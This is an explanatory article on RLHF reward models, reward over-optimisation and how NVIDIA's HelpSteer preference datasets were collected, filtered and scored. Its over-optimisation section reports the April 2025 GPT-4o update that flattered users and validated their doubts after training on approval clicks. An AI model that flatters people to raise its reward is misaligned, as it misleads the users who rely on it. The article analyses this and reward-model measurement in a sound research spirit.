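# Human preference data and reward models for chat: HelpSteer and reward over-optimisation

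## What is a reward model, and why does training a chat assistant need one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would judge that response. Developers of chat assistants use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements of a language model's responses, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then train the language model to write responses that score higher. OpenAI credited RLHF when it announced ChatGPT in 2022, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Claude, Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models whose makers have used it since. Human judgements are expensive, and Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, which open research groups could not afford. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, released between 2023 and 2025,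 are among the collections that anyone can download and inspect.

### Why human judgement needs a stand-in

A program can check the answers to some requests, such as maths problems with known results or code with tests. Developers can reward correct output on these tasks directly, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They have put rapidly growing amounts of computing power into this method since late 2024.

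Much of what people ask an assistant is not like that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the prompts that customers had sent to an early OpenAI model. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, classification and question answering only about 18%. One of their sample prompts requests a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. No program can mark that story. (The customers were trying out a model in 2022, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's traffic, which surely has more code in it.)

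People can score responses themselves, but not as many as reinforcement learning needs. The model keeps changing during training, often over thousands of batches, and each new response needs a score before the next update. OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank responses to some 33,000 prompts, then fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the last stage of training, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts for which OpenAI collected no human labels, and the reward model supplied every score. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that producing one score takes about as much compute as generating a single token, which is a word or word fragment.

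As a first step, developers pay people to write good answers and train the model to imitate them. But imitation only shows the model one acceptable answer at a time, while a comparison also shows it what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

### From rankings to a score

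Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained a family of models named InstructGPT, and the steps became the standard recipe. It begins with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers, and supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts taught the model to answer instead of just continuing the text.

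Next the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. To build the reward model, OpenAI took a fine-tuned language model and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number.

The pairs say which response won, not what number either deserves. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, bridges that gap. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

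P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is 1.0 higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the response that was preferred. The loss is 0.31 for a pair ordered correctly with a gap of 1.0, and 1.31 for the same gap in the wrong direction, so training makes the largest corrections when the network is confidently wrong.

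A Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, because adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. OpenAI set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

To test how well reward models predict people's preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time for the unseen group and 72.4% of the time for labellers whose judgements had been used in training. The labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so on this evidence the reward model predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have. Even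 so, more than a quarter of individual judgements went against the model's score, which the next stage of training uses as its goal.

### Training against the score

The literature calls the language model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The first term is the average score over many prompts and responses. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the fine-tuned model from which training started, which stays frozen.

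KL divergence measures that movement. For each response the policy writes, the natural logarithm of its probability under the starting model is subtracted from the logarithm of its probability under the current policy. The KL divergence is the average of these differences, measured in nats. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3 nats. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a β of 0.05, at which that response needs about 0.12 more reward to offset its penalty. With a much larger reward model, of 70 billion parameters, the same study got better results from a lower β of 0.0325, which fits earlier suggestions that better reward models tolerate more optimisation.

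Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model was trained on responses similar to the starting model's, so its scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data. Second, without the penalty, the policy may give the same high-scoring answer every time it gets a particular prompt.

This objective can turn small differences in reward into large differences in what the assistant writes. Its exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would prefer the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time, but at a β of 0.05 the ideal policy writes it e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. With a gap of 1.0, the other response almost disappears. Actual training may stop short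 of the exact solution, and these figures assume that nobody has rescaled the reward. Still, the objective amplifies differences in reward whether they reflect quality or something else, such as length.

The simplest way to pursue this goal is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of the result from the starting model. This gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000. Each answer takes n times as much computation to produce.

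Policy-gradient methods change the network itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the response more likely if its score is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. The methods differ mostly in how they set the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains another network to estimate the expected reward, and limits how far each update can move the policy. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, needs no such network. In the version Wang and colleagues ran, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the other three. If the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last response is 4 points above its baseline of 2 and becomes more likely, while the first is about 2.7 points below its baseline and becomes less likely.

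These methods move much further from the starting model than best-of-n does for a comparable gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution above can be rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy would be ideal. That reward is β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. The resulting loss applies directly to preference pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with larger corrections where the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. DPO in this form trains on a fixed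 set of pairs, and the policy generates no new responses during training. This makes training simpler and takes less computation, but the policy gets no feedback on responses outside the set.

### Testing the reward model, testing the assistant

Researchers test reward models on pairs of responses. RewardBench, the best-known such test in 2024, has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A reward model passes a task if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing would pass about 50% of tasks. The basis for choosing a response varies by task. In the maths and coding tasks, the chosen response is the correct one. In the hardest chat tasks, human annotators supplied some of the labels and GPT-4 supplied others. The overall score therefore combines correctness, human preference and GPT-4's preference.

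Testing the finished assistant takes a different kind of benchmark, because the assistant writes its own responses and these have to be evaluated. The evaluator is usually an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade or compare responses in place of a person. MT-Bench reports a grade out of ten. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval report how often the judge picks the assistant's response over that of a fixed comparison model. AlpacaEval 2.0 also has a length-controlled version that statistically corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

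Under MT-Bench's instructions, the judge compares two responses on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and should ignore their length and order of presentation, but these instructions are not enough to prevent position bias. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges, compared with a gap of 5.1 percentage points among their own human annotators. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge on all three benchmarks and acknowledged that it was probably weaker than the best assistants in the comparison, so it might have missed differences between them.

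### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues start from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, the measure is the proxy reward, the score that training optimises. The gold reward is a separate standard treated as true quality. Over-optimisation is further optimisation that raises the proxy reward while true quality levels off or falls. The two usually rise together up to some point, so the problem is easy to miss.

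ChatGPT's users encountered something similar in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model. The update's training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Lambert describes a user who told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied that this was incredibly powerful. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, within days of releasing it.

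OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem, and that the clicks probably amplified it, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The case is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not track quality against the amount of training, and a badly chosen mix of rewards may explain as much of the problem as over-optimisation of any one reward.

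The episode shows why "the model got better" is an ambiguous claim. It can mean that responses score higher on the reward model, that human raters like them more, as those early users apparently did, or that they are more often correct. InstructGPT already had a gap between the last two. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They also measured truthfulness separately with a question set called TruthfulQA. The larger InstructGPT models improved on it. Labellers preferred the responses of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

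## How is HelpSteer data collected?

NVIDIA hires contractors to judge chatbot responses. For the first HelpSteer dataset, one person rated each response on helpfulness and four other qualities. For the later releases, usually at least three people chose the better of two responses to the same prompt and wrote down why. NVIDIA then threw away many of these judgements, including those that differed most from the others.

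### Earlier preference datasets

In April 2022 Anthropic released HH-RLHF, the first open preference dataset for general chat, with more than 160,000 pairs of responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticises its simple prompts, the weak models behind its responses and the limited checks on its crowd workers. HH-RLHF also gives no reasons for the workers' choices. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model trained on unexplained preferences may pick up an irrelevant pattern, such as longer responses tending to win.

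Volunteers built Open Assistant, a dataset of more than 160,000 messages in 35 languages, and rated its responses for quality, creativity and humour. When NVIDIA trained a model on this data, some of the model's responses were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy, and it did poorly on tasks such as summarising, rewriting and extracting information. Wang and colleagues suspected that volunteers avoided these tasks because they involve reading a long reference text. Open Assistant's prompts average about 400 characters, compared with almost 2,500 in the first HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues also thought creativity and humour were poor general measures of helpfulness, since both can improve a story but add nothing to classifying a text.

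UltraFeedback (October 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to rate four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. NVIDIA first objected that nobody had checked these ratings against human judgement. In later papers, it added that such labels can be no more accurate than GPT-4, which picked the right response in 86.0% of RewardBench tasks. It also noted that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

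Using GPT-4's labels also posed a legal problem, because OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. NVIDIA trains its own chat models, as do many of the companies that might want preference data, so the labels were risky for them, and improvements in GPT-4's accuracy would not remove that risk. NVIDIA therefore kept ChatGPT's writing out of HelpSteer and released the datasets under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with attribution.

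### From a prompt to a pair of responses

More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users voluntarily posted their conversations. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the users' messages and deleted ChatGPT's replies. They removed non-English prompts and used simple rules to remove prompts containing code, because their annotators were not expected to know other languages or how to program. They sorted the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics and used an NVIDIA language model to score each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5. They then sampled evenly across topics and complexity levels, but gave the most complex level double weight. This probably gives rare topics and difficult requests a larger share of HelpSteer2 than they had on ShareGPT.

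About 29% of the prompts are conversations with several user messages and gaps where ChatGPT's replies had been. NVIDIA trained a separate model to fill the gaps. Its input included the user's later messages, so it could write a reply that led naturally to the next one. In one conversation, a user wants to calm an acquaintance who is about to resign, and then asks for a joke about people resigning. The model filled the gap between these messages with advice that included trying humour. For each gap, the team generated 16 candidate replies, ranked them with three scoring models and kept the one with the best average rank. Some conversations still contain contradictions or unhelpful replies, but annotators judge only the final response.

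Each prompt then gets two final responses, always from different sources. NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of them, and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, wrote 8%. People at Scale AI, the contractor that also supplied the annotators, wrote the remaining 6%. The first HelpSteer had four responses per prompt, but Wang and colleagues reduced this to two so that annotators had less to keep in mind.

### Ratings

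Annotators first check whether to skip a task. For HelpSteer2, they skipped anything containing personal data, such as a name, address or phone number. They also skipped tasks that required coding or another language, and questions about the assistant itself. They did not skip unsafe content, but gave each response a pass or fail for safety.

The annotator then rates both responses, one after the other, from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall rating. A 4 means the response does exactly what the user wanted, a 2 means it is partly helpful but misses the overall goal, and a 0 means it is useless. Correctness covers missing information as well as factual errors. Coherence covers clarity, contradictions and repetition. Complexity and verbosity describe the response rather than grade it. A complexity of 4 means an expert could have written it, and a verbosity of 4 means it is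 long for what the prompt asked.

In one example from the annotators' instructions, the prompt is a paragraph about a song, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether it contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A full sentence stating that there are no religious comments gets the same scores for correctness and coherence but only 3 for helpfulness, presumably because the user asked for a yes or no. It gets 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity.

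Three annotators rate each response. If their helpfulness ratings differ by more than 2 points, two more annotators rate it too. Each response has 3.41 annotators on average.

### Choosing the better response

The same annotators also compare the two responses directly. NVIDIA released these comparisons later in 2024 as HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators can rate Response 1 as slightly better, better or much better, which NVIDIA stores as −1, −2 or −3, or rate Response 2 the same way, stored as 1, 2 or 3. The seventh option is that neither response is valid, for cases where both are so bad that picking a winner is pointless, as in one example where both get the time in Singapore wrong.

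Annotators cannot declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look harder for small differences. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had a consistent winner, so the comparisons captured differences that the ratings had missed. However, some annotators wrote in their explanations that the responses were equally good.

NVIDIA told annotators to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. One sample prompt asks for four actions that increase oxygen emissions, labelled with lower-case letters starting from D. The first response follows the format and suggests planting trees and growing algae. The second uses capital letters and claims that exercise increases oxygen emissions, although exercise consumes oxygen. The sample annotation marks the first response as much better and mentions both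 the capital letters and the false claim about exercise.

NVIDIA asked annotators to slightly prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. It also asked them to prefer better formatting, even when the prompt had not requested any. A reward model trained on their choices may therefore favour good formatting partly because of this instruction.

### Filtering the judgements

To reduce each set of preferences to one label, NVIDIA keeps the three that are closest together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, four annotators choose −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which have a spread of 4. NVIDIA excludes any item with a spread above 2. This rule removed about 10% of the tasks.

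If the spread is small enough, the label is the average of the three choices kept, rounded to the nearest whole number. For example, if the choices were −3, 1, 2 and 2, NVIDIA would keep 1, 2 and 2, average them to 1.67 and store a label of 2, meaning that Response 2 is better. The label would not record that one annotator found Response 1 much better.

Ties can reappear at this stage. If two annotators slightly prefer Response 1 and one slightly prefers Response 2, the average of −1, −1 and 1 rounds to 0. Ties made up 22% of the items that had passed the first filter, and the team excluded them from training as well, leaving 7,118 pairs.

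For the ratings, Wang and colleagues likewise kept the three annotations that agreed most. They then dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Scale AI had already put each annotation through at least two human reviews and removed the work of annotators it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. In total, Scale AI and NVIDIA discarded roughly 50% of the annotations collected for HelpSteer2, leaving 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

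### What the agreement figures mean

NVIDIA measures agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores. Ratings of 0 and 4 therefore count 16 times as much as ratings of 0 and 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

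| Stage | Preference | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.489 | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After first changes | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final | 0.878 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

For preferences, the middle row shows the result after the team kept the three choices closest to each other and removed items with a wide spread. The final row also excludes ties. The increase from 0.489 to 0.878 comes entirely from leaving judgements out.

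The increase in agreement on the ratings is harder to interpret. Between the first two rows, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the instructions, such as whether coherence should take earlier messages into account. This could have produced a real improvement in agreement. But they also began to keep only the closest three ratings and to remove annotators who often disagreed, and Wang and colleagues do not separate the effects. The final step again only removes disagreement.

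Filtering can produce a high kappa even when annotators agree only by chance. Suppose three annotators choose at random among the six preferences without reading the responses. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 have a spread of 2 or less, so 28% of the items would pass the filter. Among those items, kappa would be about 0.83, or 0.86 after removing ties. (If −1 and 1 counted as one step apart instead of two, kappa would be 0.76 before removing ties and 0.77 after.) These figures are close to NVIDIA's.

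Only about 10% of the NVIDIA annotators' tasks failed the spread test, whereas 72% would fail if three annotators rated at random. Still, the share of items discarded and the initial kappa of 0.489 are better measures of how far people agree than the final kappa of 0.878. Even the initial kappa may not apply to ordinary users, because the annotators all worked from the same detailed instructions.

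Filtering out contradictory labels can still be sensible, because they may make the reward model harder to train. But the model is then trained only on responses that people more or less agreed about, and later has to score responses they would disagree about.

The low figures for coherence are also likely due to most HelpSteer2 responses scoring near the top of the scale, with an average of 3.64 out of 4. When nearly all ratings are similar, chance produces little disagreement, so even small differences between annotators lower kappa.

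### How the releases differ

| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) | HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 37,120 rated responses | 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts | 7,118 pairs without ties | 40,476 pairs including ties |
| Prompts | Scale AI and templates | Mostly ShareGPT | Same as HelpSteer2 | WildChat and ShareGPT |
| Responses | One NVIDIA model | NVIDIA models, Mixtral and people | Same as HelpSteer2 | 17 models |
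| Annotators | About 200, all in the US | About 1,000, all in the US | Same as HelpSteer2 | Over 6,400 in 77 countries or regions |
| Annotators per item | 1 | At least 3 | Usually 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Label | Five ratings, 0 to 4 | Five ratings, 0 to 4 | Seven-option choice and reason | Seven-option choice and reason |
| Languages | English | English | English | English and 13 others |
| Final kappa | None | 0.791 for helpfulness | 0.878 | 0.890 |

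For the first HelpSteer, annotators rated each response without comparing it to the others. Wang and colleagues preferred this because the work grows in proportion to the number of responses, whereas the number of possible pairs grows with its square. Ranking reduces this advantage, since OpenAI got 36 pairs from a single ranking of nine responses. Annotators had to pass English tests, take a training course and rate 35 sample responses before they could start. But each response received only one rating, so NVIDIA could not measure agreement between annotators. The agreement score of 0.465 at the start of HelpSteer2, which used instructions derived from the original ones, suggests that another annotator would have rated many of the 2023 responses differently.

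NVIDIA later trained the same base model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, on each of four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The model trained on the first HelpSteer scored lowest, at 66.1%, compared with 73.9% for HH-RLHF, 79.1% for Open Assistant and 88.8% for HelpSteer2. Extra annotators are only one possible reason for HelpSteer2's lead, since its prompts and responses were also new. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to search for the best weights for combining the five ratings, which probably inflates HelpSteer2's score. Still, HelpSteer2 has fewer than a tenth as many pairs as HH-RLHF, so a larger dataset is not always better.

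HelpSteer3-Preference covers tasks that HelpSteer2's annotators could not judge. Of its 40,476 pairs, 18,638 are general chat, 4,918 are on science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM), 8,857 are on code and 8,063 are in languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM tasks, software engineering experience for the code tasks and fluency in the relevant language for the non-English tasks. NVIDIA told them to penalise answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style.

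The annotators came from 77 countries or regions, but 85% of those who worked on general chat were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The code annotators were more spread out, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual data, while Indonesian and Polish make up about 2% each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the categories do not overlap, so the dataset has no coding questions in Korean, for example.

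NVIDIA excluded more topics from HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators still skipped personal data, but also requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, such as which stock to invest in. The rule applied whatever the user's intention, so annotators had to skip a novelist's question about how a character might build a bomb. The HelpSteer2 instructions had no rule about high-risk advice, and one of their examples asks how to prevent and treat eczema. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3-Preference would have to judge medical advice by extrapolating from other subjects.

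Annotators could use a search engine to check facts, but NVIDIA banned them from using AI tools or copying AI-generated text. Both contractors, Scale AI and the translation company Translated, took measures to enforce the ban. NVIDIA wanted human labels, and an annotator who asked a chatbot which response was better would have submitted a machine label.

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for the new dataset, with ties included. The figure for HelpSteer2-Preference with ties is 0.843, a difference of 0.047. They compare the new figure with 0.878 instead, which understates the difference because it excludes ties.

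Part of that difference may come from how strongly annotators stated their preferences. In the general, STEM and code data, labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other. In HelpSteer2-Preference and the multilingual data, they cluster around a tie. Strong preferences in both directions increase the disagreement expected by chance, which raises kappa even if annotators agree no more closely. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be more decisive than Translated's, or that ShareGPT's older prompts produced more evenly matched responses. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. Whatever the cause, "better" may mean different things in different parts of the data.

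NVIDIA used the same prompts and responses for a companion dataset of written feedback and edits. *HelpSteer3* (2025) reports that more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions took part. One group described in writing how helpful each response was, and separate groups rewrote responses using that feedback. NVIDIA used the results to train one model that criticises a response and another that revises it. These models run while the assistant is answering a user, so they can improve a response without training the assistant further.

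### More recent human preference data

Researchers still used HelpSteer3 in 2026. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of reward models that write critiques, takes all 12,000 of its examples with human critiques from HelpSteer3. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF and a set of preferences from online forums to represent human judgements of helpfulness. This suggests that nothing had fully replaced HelpSteer3 by then, though a newer HelpSteer release could have existed.

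Several other collections of human judgements appeared in 2025, but most are for testing reward models rather than training them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists, among others, WQ-LMArena, which has one person's judgement for each writing task, and LitBench, which uses upvote counts.

MultiPref treats disagreement differently from HelpSteer2. Two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the subject judged each of its 10,461 pairs, and they could declare a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of their judgements were ties. This is close to the 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs that averaged out to a tie after a forced choice, although the 26% is a share of individual judgements and the 22% is a share of pairs.

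PRISM (2024) and Community Alignment (2025) depart further from NVIDIA's approach. The people who write the prompts in these datasets also judge the responses, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes. PRISM's users score every response from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's users pick the best of four. Both projects recruited people from varied social and cultural backgrounds and recorded details about them, so researchers can study who prefers what. HelpSteer's annotators mostly judge answers to other people's questions, and NVIDIA's filters remove many of the cases where they disagree.

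## What do the attribute ratings measure, and where do they mislead?

HelpSteer's annotators rate responses on five attributes, some of which overlap. Helpfulness and correctness ratings are strongly correlated, while complexity and verbosity are only weakly related to helpfulness. All five ratings are also opinions. A high correctness rating means that annotators believed the response, and people are more likely to miss false statements in confident writing.

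### How annotators apply the attributes

One example from the first HelpSteer instructions is a paragraph about blue light, followed by a request to summarise it in two sentences. According to the paragraph, doctors associate short-wavelength light with eye damage, and computer screens and televisions emit more blue light than other electronics. One sample response just copies the opening sentence, which states that blue light is naturally present in light, including sunlight. Another is a real two-sentence summary. Wang and colleagues give them these ratings:

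| Attribute | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 | Copied sentence | Real summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Completely misses what the user wanted | Does exactly what the user wanted | 0 | 4 |
| Correctness | All wrong, or task not attempted | Accurate, complete and task done | 1 | 4 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | Children can understand it | An expert could have written it | 1 | 3 |
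| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Long or detailed for this prompt | 1 | 2 |

The copied sentence is true, but it gets only 1 for correctness because correctness includes doing what the prompt asked. In the HelpSteer2 instructions, NVIDIA called the attribute "correctness/completeness" and added checkboxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing information and failure to address a false premise. Without the checkboxes, a low rating could mean either that the response contains a falsehood or that it leaves something out.

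NVIDIA's later instructions also make some errors count more than others. In an example from HelpSteer3-Preference, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Wang and colleagues rank the first response higher because the user wanted to know the winner. Annotators also had to lower the correctness rating of answers that were out of date as of July 2024, unless the response mentioned the limits of the model's knowledge.

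The verbosity rating does not separate padding from useful detail. NVIDIA told annotators that a response could be verbose because it repeats itself or because it is full of insight, and both kinds can get a 4. Complexity is hard to rate consistently. In the blue-light example, the third response is another two-sentence summary in similar language, but it got 2 for complexity while the first summary got 3.

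### How the attributes relate to helpfulness

Wang and colleagues used Pearson's correlation to measure how closely each attribute follows helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means that the two ratings lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in helpfulness that one attribute accounts for by itself.

| Attribute | HelpSteer correlation | Share of variation | HelpSteer2 correlation | Share of variation |
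|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 72.7% | 0.943 | 88.9% |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 40.3% | 0.498 | 24.8% |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 5.6% | 0.181 | 3.3% |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 6.5% | 0.060 | 0.4% |

Wang and colleagues also predicted helpfulness in the first HelpSteer from the other four attributes together. These explained 73.0% of the variation, and Wang and colleagues described this as a comprehensive account of what makes a response helpful. But correctness alone explains 72.7%, so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. Each attribute's contribution was statistically significant, but with 37,000 responses even a tiny contribution can be statistically significant.

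Correctness correlated more strongly with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in the first HelpSteer, and coherence less strongly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer models' responses were nearly all coherent, so factual accuracy determined how helpful they were. This makes sense for coherence, since an attribute that hardly varies can't explain much. But the increase for correctness may come from averaging, because HelpSteer2 averages several people's ratings, whereas each rating in the first HelpSteer came from one person. Averaging cancels out some random error, which raises correlations even if annotators care about the same things as before. Helpfulness ratings also varied more in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27 instead of 0.98, which tends to raise correlations too.

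Wang and colleagues welcomed the low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness, since a reward model trained on these ratings could learn that long responses are not especially helpful. Response length in characters had a similarly low correlation with helpfulness, at 0.085. However, both correlations were calculated across all kinds of prompts, so if annotators liked detail in answers to some prompts and disliked it in others, the two effects could cancel out.

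HelpSteer leaves out creativity and humour. Wang and colleagues supported this choice with data from Open Assistant, where creativity had a correlation of 0.34 with overall quality and humour had −0.10. But creativity could have a low correlation with quality across all tasks and still matter a great deal in some of them.

### Two readings of 0.943

The obvious explanation for the 0.943 correlation is that correctness largely determines helpfulness, since a wrong answer is rarely useful and a complete and accurate one usually is. Another is that annotators form one overall impression of a response and use it for both ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. The rating definitions make these explanations hard to tell apart, because a response must do what the user asked to get a 4 on either attribute.

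The agreement figures allow a rough check. After filtering, kappa was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. If that is the reliability of one person's rating, a standard formula puts the reliability of a three-person average at

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If helpfulness and correctness measured exactly the same quality, and an annotator's errors on one were independent of their errors on the other, the correlation between the averages would be about 0.92. The actual correlation is slightly higher, so the errors are probably correlated, with annotators who are too generous about correctness also being too generous about helpfulness. The difference is small, but NVIDIA's filtering inflates kappa, so the true limit is probably below 0.92.

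Even this doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because an annotator who misses a false statement will overrate the response's correctness and, reasonably, its helpfulness too. Under either interpretation, the correctness rating is a poor independent check on the helpfulness rating.

A better test would have different people rate the two attributes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came close to this. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of model outputs, while another marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error. Refusals to answer had the strongest effect on the quality ratings, and factual errors lowered them by much less. This suggests that some of HelpSteer2's 0.943 correlation comes from having the same person give both ratings. The study can't show how much, because factual accuracy is narrower than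 HelpSteer's correctness and the crowd workers were judging different outputs.

The first HelpSteer paper gives some indirect evidence that the helpfulness and correctness ratings are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write responses matching requested attribute ratings, then repeated the training with one attribute left out each time. On TruthfulQA, the factual question set, the full version scored 0.561. The score fell to 0.547 without correctness and rose to 0.575 without helpfulness. They concluded that pursuing helpfulness alone might make a model less correct. But the score fell even further without verbosity, to 0.522, and it is hard to see why verbosity ratings would matter more for truthfulness than correctness ratings. The differences may be mostly noise between training runs.

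In the HelpSteer3-Preference instructions, NVIDIA defines helpfulness as an overall rating that takes all the other attributes into account. A high correlation between helpfulness and correctness would therefore result partly from the definition.

### What comparisons catch

Ratings and direct comparisons mostly agree. HelpSteer2-Preference reports a correlation of 0.902 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of strong preferences and by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences. Comparisons still produced a consistent winner in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, but "consistent" seems to mean only that the average preference does not round to zero, which can happen by chance. Suppose three annotators see no difference between two responses but can't declare a tie, so each picks one at random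 as slightly better. All three will pick the same response 25% of the time, and the pair will have a winner. With five annotators, at least three always pick the same response. NVIDIA keeps the three closest judgements, so the pair would have a winner every time.

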